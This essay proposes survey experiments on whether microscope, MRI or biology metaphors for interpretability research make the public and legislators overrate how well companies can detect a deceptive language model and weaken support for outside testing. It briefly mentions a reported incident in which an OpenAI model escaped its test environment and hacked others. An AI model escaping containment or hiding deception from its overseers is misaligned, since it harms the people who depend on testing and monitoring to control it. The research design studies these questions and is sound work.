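Evidence from outside AI gives little reason to think that politicians see through frames better than the public does, even though they use frames themselves. In 2018 Lior Sheffer and colleagues published four decision experiments comparing serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with people who weren't politicians. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgment, and sometimes more so. For example, they took different risks depending on whether a choice involved gains or losses, and they were more inclined to stay with a failing course of action in which they had already invested.

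In randomized survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues found that the politicians were worse at interpreting information that contradicted their political attitudes, and that giving them more evidence increased the influence of those attitudes. An official who already trusts AI companies might therefore read a detailed interpretability report as reassurance, while one who distrusts them might notice only the error nodes. More technical detail would not necessarily bring their views closer together.

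The results are good reason to doubt that officials are immune to framing in general. But neither study involved a metaphor, so the results don't show that a particular metaphor for AI would change officials' judgments.

Party may matter more for officials than for the public, and its influence could change over time. In the crime experiments, the metaphors had little or no effect on Republicans, possibly because their opinions were settled. Schiff and Schiff found no party difference in 2021, when AI was a new subject in most legislatures, but by 2025 it was less clear that this would last. Schiff (2025) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine how a subject that began as bipartisan may become polarized. As legislators come to associate AI rules with one party, new descriptions of the technology will probably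 influence them less, because they will already have taken a side.

The small number of officials also limits experiments on them. If 129 legislators were split into two groups and asked a yes-or-no question, the groups would have to differ by about 25 percentage points for an 80% chance of a significant result. Even an experiment on every US state legislator would be too small to reliably detect a two-point effect, the size Brugman and colleagues found for metaphorical wording.

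## Designing a test of the microscope, MRI and biology metaphors

Experiments have varied how they describe crime, AI systems, experts' knowledge and AI policy, but nine searches, four on the preprint server arXiv and five on the open web, found none that varied how a text describes interpretability research. The search terms covered microscope, MRI, brain-scan, biology, "black box" and "look inside" wording, as well as lay trust, support for regulation and state legislators. The searches did not include PubMed, news archives or psychology databases, so such an experiment could still exist there.

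The closest match is an experiment in *Neural Transparency* by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025). They asked 80 Americans to write the instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. To predict the chatbot's character, they had a small language model answer questions under pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate or to be detached. For each trait, they subtracted the model's average internal activity in one set of answers from its average in the other, which gave a direction. They then scored a new chatbot by how far its instructions pushed the activity in that direction. Before chatting, 42 participants saw these scores in a wheel-shaped chart, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

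Afterward, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than those who had not (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042). They rated the chart as very helpful, but they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior, and they revised their instructions no more often. The trust result is fragile, because the chart group had already reported slightly more trust before seeing the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People predicted the trait scores only before the chart appeared, and they misjudged 11 of 15, so the experiment did not test whether the chart would improve their predictions. Everyone in the chart group read the same description of it, so the experiment also can't show what effect calling it a brain scan would have had.

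Other recent tests are less closely related to these metaphors. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated charts that explain AI predictions. When a language model's written explanation accompanied the chart, perceived understanding averaged 3.96 out of 5 instead of 3.61, and trust 4.01 instead of 3.76, but both are self-ratings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. The essay *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* predicts that the public would worry more about AI if it knew that these systems are black boxes, which would help advocates of regulation. Its author asks readers for hard data. An experiment on "seeing inside" metaphors would instead test whether people worry less when they hear that researchers can look inside AI systems.

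### One finding in eight versions

The experiment needs a real finding that a few sentences can explain. The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme is a good choice because the researchers checked it by changing the model's internal activity. *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares several language models, describes planning circuits similar to Haiku's. TIME wrote that Claude had the word "rabbit" in mind, but the texts below avoid such phrases because they would add anthropomorphic wording to the metaphor being tested.

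The literal version reads:

> Researchers at Anthropic have developed a new method for studying the company's language model, Claude. They trained a second network to break Claude's internal activity down into signals that people can label. They examined Claude while it completed a couplet that began, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A signal for the word "rabbit" was active before Claude started the second line, and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the signal, the line ended with "habit".

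The microscope version reads:

> Researchers at Anthropic have built a kind of microscope for studying the company's language model, Claude. They trained a second network to break Claude's internal activity down into signals that people can label. They put Claude under the microscope while it completed a couplet that began, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Before Claude started the second line, they saw a signal for the word "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When they suppressed the signal, the line ended with "habit" instead.

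The MRI version reads:

> Researchers at Anthropic have built a kind of MRI scanner for studying the company's language model, Claude. They trained a second network to break down Claude's internal activity into signals that people can label. They then scanned Claude while it completed a couplet that began, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Before Claude started the second line, the scan showed a signal for the word "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When they suppressed the signal, the line ended with "habit".

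The biology version reads:

> Researchers at Anthropic have begun studying the company's language model, Claude, the way biologists study a living organism. They trained a second network to break Claude's internal activity down into signals that people can label. They then observed the organism while it completed a couplet that began, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Before Claude started the second line, they found a signal for the word "rabbit", the equivalent of an active cell, and the line ended with that word. When they suppressed the signal, the line ended with "habit".

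Amodei compares a tool he hopes to have one day to an MRI, whereas this text applies the metaphor to existing research, as some journalists do. All four texts mention the second network, which a journalist who writes "microscope" might leave out. This keeps the facts constant but probably makes the metaphors less influential than they are in the press.

Each text then ends with one of two sentences. The first states the method's limits: "So far, the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts, and gave the researchers useful insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried." The second is a filler of about the same length that contains no information about the research: "A couplet is a pair of lines in a poem that usually have the same rhythm and rhyme with each other, and poets often use one to end a longer poem." A sentence about the published papers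 would be a worse filler because people feel they understand more when they know that experts' explanations are available.

The limits sentence doesn't mention deception, so that the researcher can tell whether readers draw their own conclusions about lying models from the method's limits. If it warned that the method could miss a lying model, readers could repeat the warning when asked about lying models.

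Pairing each of the four texts with each of the two endings gives eight versions, so the experiment can test whether the limits sentence has a different effect when the text contains a metaphor. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found an interaction of this kind in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Their pictures of AI did not influence opinion by themselves but did in combination with the text, which an experiment on pictures alone would have missed.

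The results might also depend on which finding the text describes, so half of the participants should read about the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin instead of the couplet, in the same eight versions.

### Why two controls

The literal text shows what the metaphor adds to the facts, which the FrameWorks Institute could not measure with only a no-text control.

The test also needs a control group that reads no text, because all four texts, including the literal one, might make people equally more confident that companies can detect a deceptive model. Without that group, a researcher would see no difference between the versions and conclude that the metaphors are harmless, when any news of the research would have reassured readers. This is plausible because people who watched the machine video by Chen and colleagues became more confident, though it used no metaphor of seeing inside.

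The ninth group should therefore read nothing about interpretability. Giving this group a paragraph of the same length on another subject, such as how engineers inspect bridges, is better than sending it straight to the questions, because the groups then spend similar effort and impatient people have the same chance to drop out. All nine groups should take part in the same weeks, because news can change opinions. For example, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that used the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, to illustrate deception by AI.

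### Four outcomes

Participants should answer the questions in the order below, with the test last so that its statements can't influence the other answers.

| Outcome | Question |
|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | "How well do you understand how researchers study what happens inside a language model?" (1 to 7, where 7 means "I could explain each step and what the method might miss") |
| Detection of a deceptive model | "If a language model were misleading its users, how likely is it that the company's researchers would discover this by examining the model?" (0 to 100%) |
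| Required outside testing | "Companies should have to let independent experts test a new model before release, even if this delays it by several months." (1 to 7) |
| Measured understanding | Six statements to mark as "shown" or "not shown" by the research, and one prediction |

The research shows that changing a signal changed what Claude wrote, so that could be one statement. It doesn't show that Claude plans every poem it writes, or that researchers can now read all of its activity, so those could be others. Readers of every version can sort these correctly, because one couplet can't establish a general claim. The test should avoid statements such as "other language models also plan rhymes". The text doesn't show this, but someone who knows the later research might reasonably mark it as true.

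Participants predict what would happen if the researchers replaced the "rabbit" signal with one for "green". According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025), the researchers did this and the rhyme broke. Someone who understands that the signal influences the ending has a good chance of predicting this.

The detection question has no known correct answer, so the experiment can compare the groups' estimates but can't score them. In an earlier text that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic suggested that interpretability techniques might make it possible to monitor models for deception, but the review *Understanding Large Language Models* says the field still lags far behind its aspirations. An estimate of 95% would therefore be hard to defend.

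The policy question includes a delay because outside testing is already popular, and without the delay most answers would be near the top of the scale. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, 73% favored slow, heavily regulated AI development, and about as many wanted extensive testing before release, as for medicines. Participants should also say whether outside testing is unnecessary if a company has examined its model's interior and found nothing wrong, because a single question could hide opposite reactions to the method.

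Earlier experiments produced conflicting results about the direction to expect. In the 2024 experiment on news articles, stressing AI's benefits did not reduce support for regulation. But *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a study of 2,142 Americans, found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact did reduce that support. The tests should therefore count differences in either direction.

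### Results for and against each worry

The researchers should publish their criteria before collecting data. In the table, "no meaningful difference" means that the whole 95% confidence interval lies within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. A p-value above 0.05 would not be enough to show this.

| Worry about the metaphors | Result in its favor | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers feel they understand more than they do | Higher perceived understanding than with the literal text, but no better test score | No meaningful difference in perceived understanding, or an equal rise in test scores |
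| Readers overestimate what the research shows | More unsupported statements marked "shown" than with the literal text | No meaningful difference in such errors |
| Readers trust companies too much to detect deception | Higher estimates of detection than with the literal text | No meaningful difference |
| Readers want less oversight | Less support for outside testing, or more people who consider it unnecessary after a company's own examination | No meaningful difference on either question |

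If a metaphor raises estimates of detection only when the limits sentence is missing, writers can keep the metaphor and add the sentence. If the estimates stay high even with the sentence, the metaphor itself is the problem. If all four texts raise estimates equally compared with the no-text group, replacing "microscope" with literal wording would not help.

### How many people the eight versions need

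For average ratings, the sample-size formula from the crime experiments becomes

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d²

where n is the number of people in each of the two groups compared. For a small effect (d = 0.2), n is 392. But the number needed per version depends on the comparison.

| Comparison, with an effect of 0.2 | People per version | Total for eight versions |
|---|---|---|
| One metaphor against the literal text, averaged over both endings | 196 | 1,568 |
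| One single version against another | 392 | 3,136 |
| Whether the limits sentence has a different effect beside a metaphor than in the literal text | 784 | 6,272 |

The first comparison needs half as many people per version because each metaphor appears in two versions. The last needs twice as many as the second because it subtracts one difference from another, and each of the four averages adds chance error. An effect of 0.2 in the last comparison would mean, for example, that the microscope metaphor raises perceived understanding by 0.2 standard deviations without the limits sentence and not at all with it.

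The experiment needs 7,056 participants, with 784 in each of the nine groups. A sample of that size could detect an average metaphor effect of 0.1, or about 0.13 after a strict correction for testing three metaphors on four outcomes. If a metaphor had no effect, its confidence interval would meet the criterion for "no meaningful difference" about 97% of the time.

This is probably enough for beliefs, but not for policy judgments. If the effect on support for outside testing is 0.04, the average for metaphorical wording in political experiments, each wording needs about 9,800 people, or more than 39,000 across the eight versions. A smaller study could find a large effect on policy judgments or rule one out, but it couldn't show that the metaphors have no effect on them.

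Asking participants some of the questions a few weeks before the experiment is cheaper than recruiting more people. Adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. With r = 0.6, the sample falls by 36%, from 784 people per version to about 500. The earlier survey could also ask about trust in AI companies and perceived risk, which *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used to predict support for slowing AI development and banning some systems among 1,099 Americans.

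The researchers should check participants' attention before anyone reads a text and then analyze everyone they assigned to a version. Excluding people who fail the test at the end would remove the readers whom the text had misled.

### Legislators who answer

Policymakers are hard to survey. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey about AI policy that was emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Responses came from 129 offices, a rate of about 2%, which the researchers describe as typical.

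A more hopeful assumption about response rates comes from Huynh (2026), *A National Survey of State Legislators' Views on Health Infrastructure*, which registers a framing experiment on rural hospitals. Huynh planned to invite about 7,000 legislators, offer them between nothing and $100, send up to three reminders and telephone some of them. The power calculation assumes a response rate of 15% to 25%, roughly nine to fourteen times the rate in the AI survey.

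The table shows the smallest effect on an average rating that each sample could reliably detect, in standard deviations.

| Legislators who respond | Comparing two of the eight versions | Comparing the literal text with one metaphor, no other versions |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 1,050 (15% of 7,000) | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1,750 (25% of 7,000) | 0.27 | 0.13 |

With 129 responses, each version would have about 16 readers, enough to detect only a very large effect. The eight-version design is therefore for the public. Legislators should see at most two versions, preferably the literal text and the metaphor with the largest effect on the public, both without the limits sentence. For a yes-or-no question on outside testing with opinion evenly split, 1,050 responses could be enough to detect a gap of 8.6 points, the figure Huynh gives for the hospital experiment, and 1,750 could be enough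 to detect a gap of about 6.7 points.

Legislators who answer a survey on AI may also know more about it than those who don't, so the result would apply mainly to those who answer. Assigning texts separately within each state and party, as Huynh does for payments and reminders, would at least prevent a chance imbalance between the parties.

Researchers can avoid the low response rate by emailing every office and counting clicks, as Schiff and Schiff did, because offices that ignore the email are still included in the results. But a click would not show whether a legislator believes the research can expose a deceptive model.

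### Staff and local officials

Legislative staff could reasonably stand in for legislators on one part of the question. They often read a report before the legislator does, and some of the 129 offices may have answered through an aide. Unlike the public version, a staff experiment could measure what readers pass on to a legislator. Participants would write a two-sentence summary of the text for their legislator, and coders who don't know which version each participant read would note whether the summary repeats the metaphor and whether it mentions the method's limits. Since colleagues talk, everyone in an office should get the same version, so the sample size depends more on the number of offices than on the number of staff. Staff don't vote on legislation, and their opinions on outside testing may differ from their legislator's.

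Local officials are far more numerous, and researchers have surveyed them on AI before. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Horowitz and Kahn that found bipartisan support among local policymakers for using AI in planning for natural disasters. But a city council rarely decides whether a company must have its model tested before release, though it does decide whether to buy a chatbot for its website. A fairer question would be whether the city should demand an independent test from the seller or accept the seller's statement that it has examined the model's interior.

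Neither staff nor local officials can simply stand in for legislators. If all three groups read the same two texts, the researchers could see whether the effects point in the same direction. Agreement would be weak evidence with only 129 legislators, because the estimate for legislators would be compatible with almost any plausible effect.

### Two weeks later, and after several articles

The impression a reader forms from one paragraph may not last, so the researchers should ask everyone the same questions again two weeks later, without showing the text. If 30% don't return, about 550 people would remain per version, enough to detect an average metaphor effect of about 0.12. The researchers should also report how many people dropped out of each group, since uneven losses would make the groups harder to compare.

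People also meet these metaphors repeatedly, and Karny and colleagues suggest following users over several sessions for a similar reason. A second experiment could use only the literal and microscope wordings and vary how many articles people read about the research. Half of each wording group would read one article on the research and two on unrelated subjects, and the other half would read three on the research, a week apart. The three could cover the rhyme, the capital of Texas and Claude's apparent use of a shared set of concepts when translating between languages. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the microscope wording's effect after one article and after three would require the same 784 people in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in total.

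If the gap between microscope and literal readers grows with each article, that would support the critics who worry about years of exposure. A constant gap would suggest that most of the effect comes from the first article, though three weeks is short compared with years of news. Many participants will have seen such metaphors before the experiment, so the earlier survey should ask what they have read about how AI works, without mentioning microscopes or scans. The researchers can then check whether the texts have less effect on people who already know the comparison.
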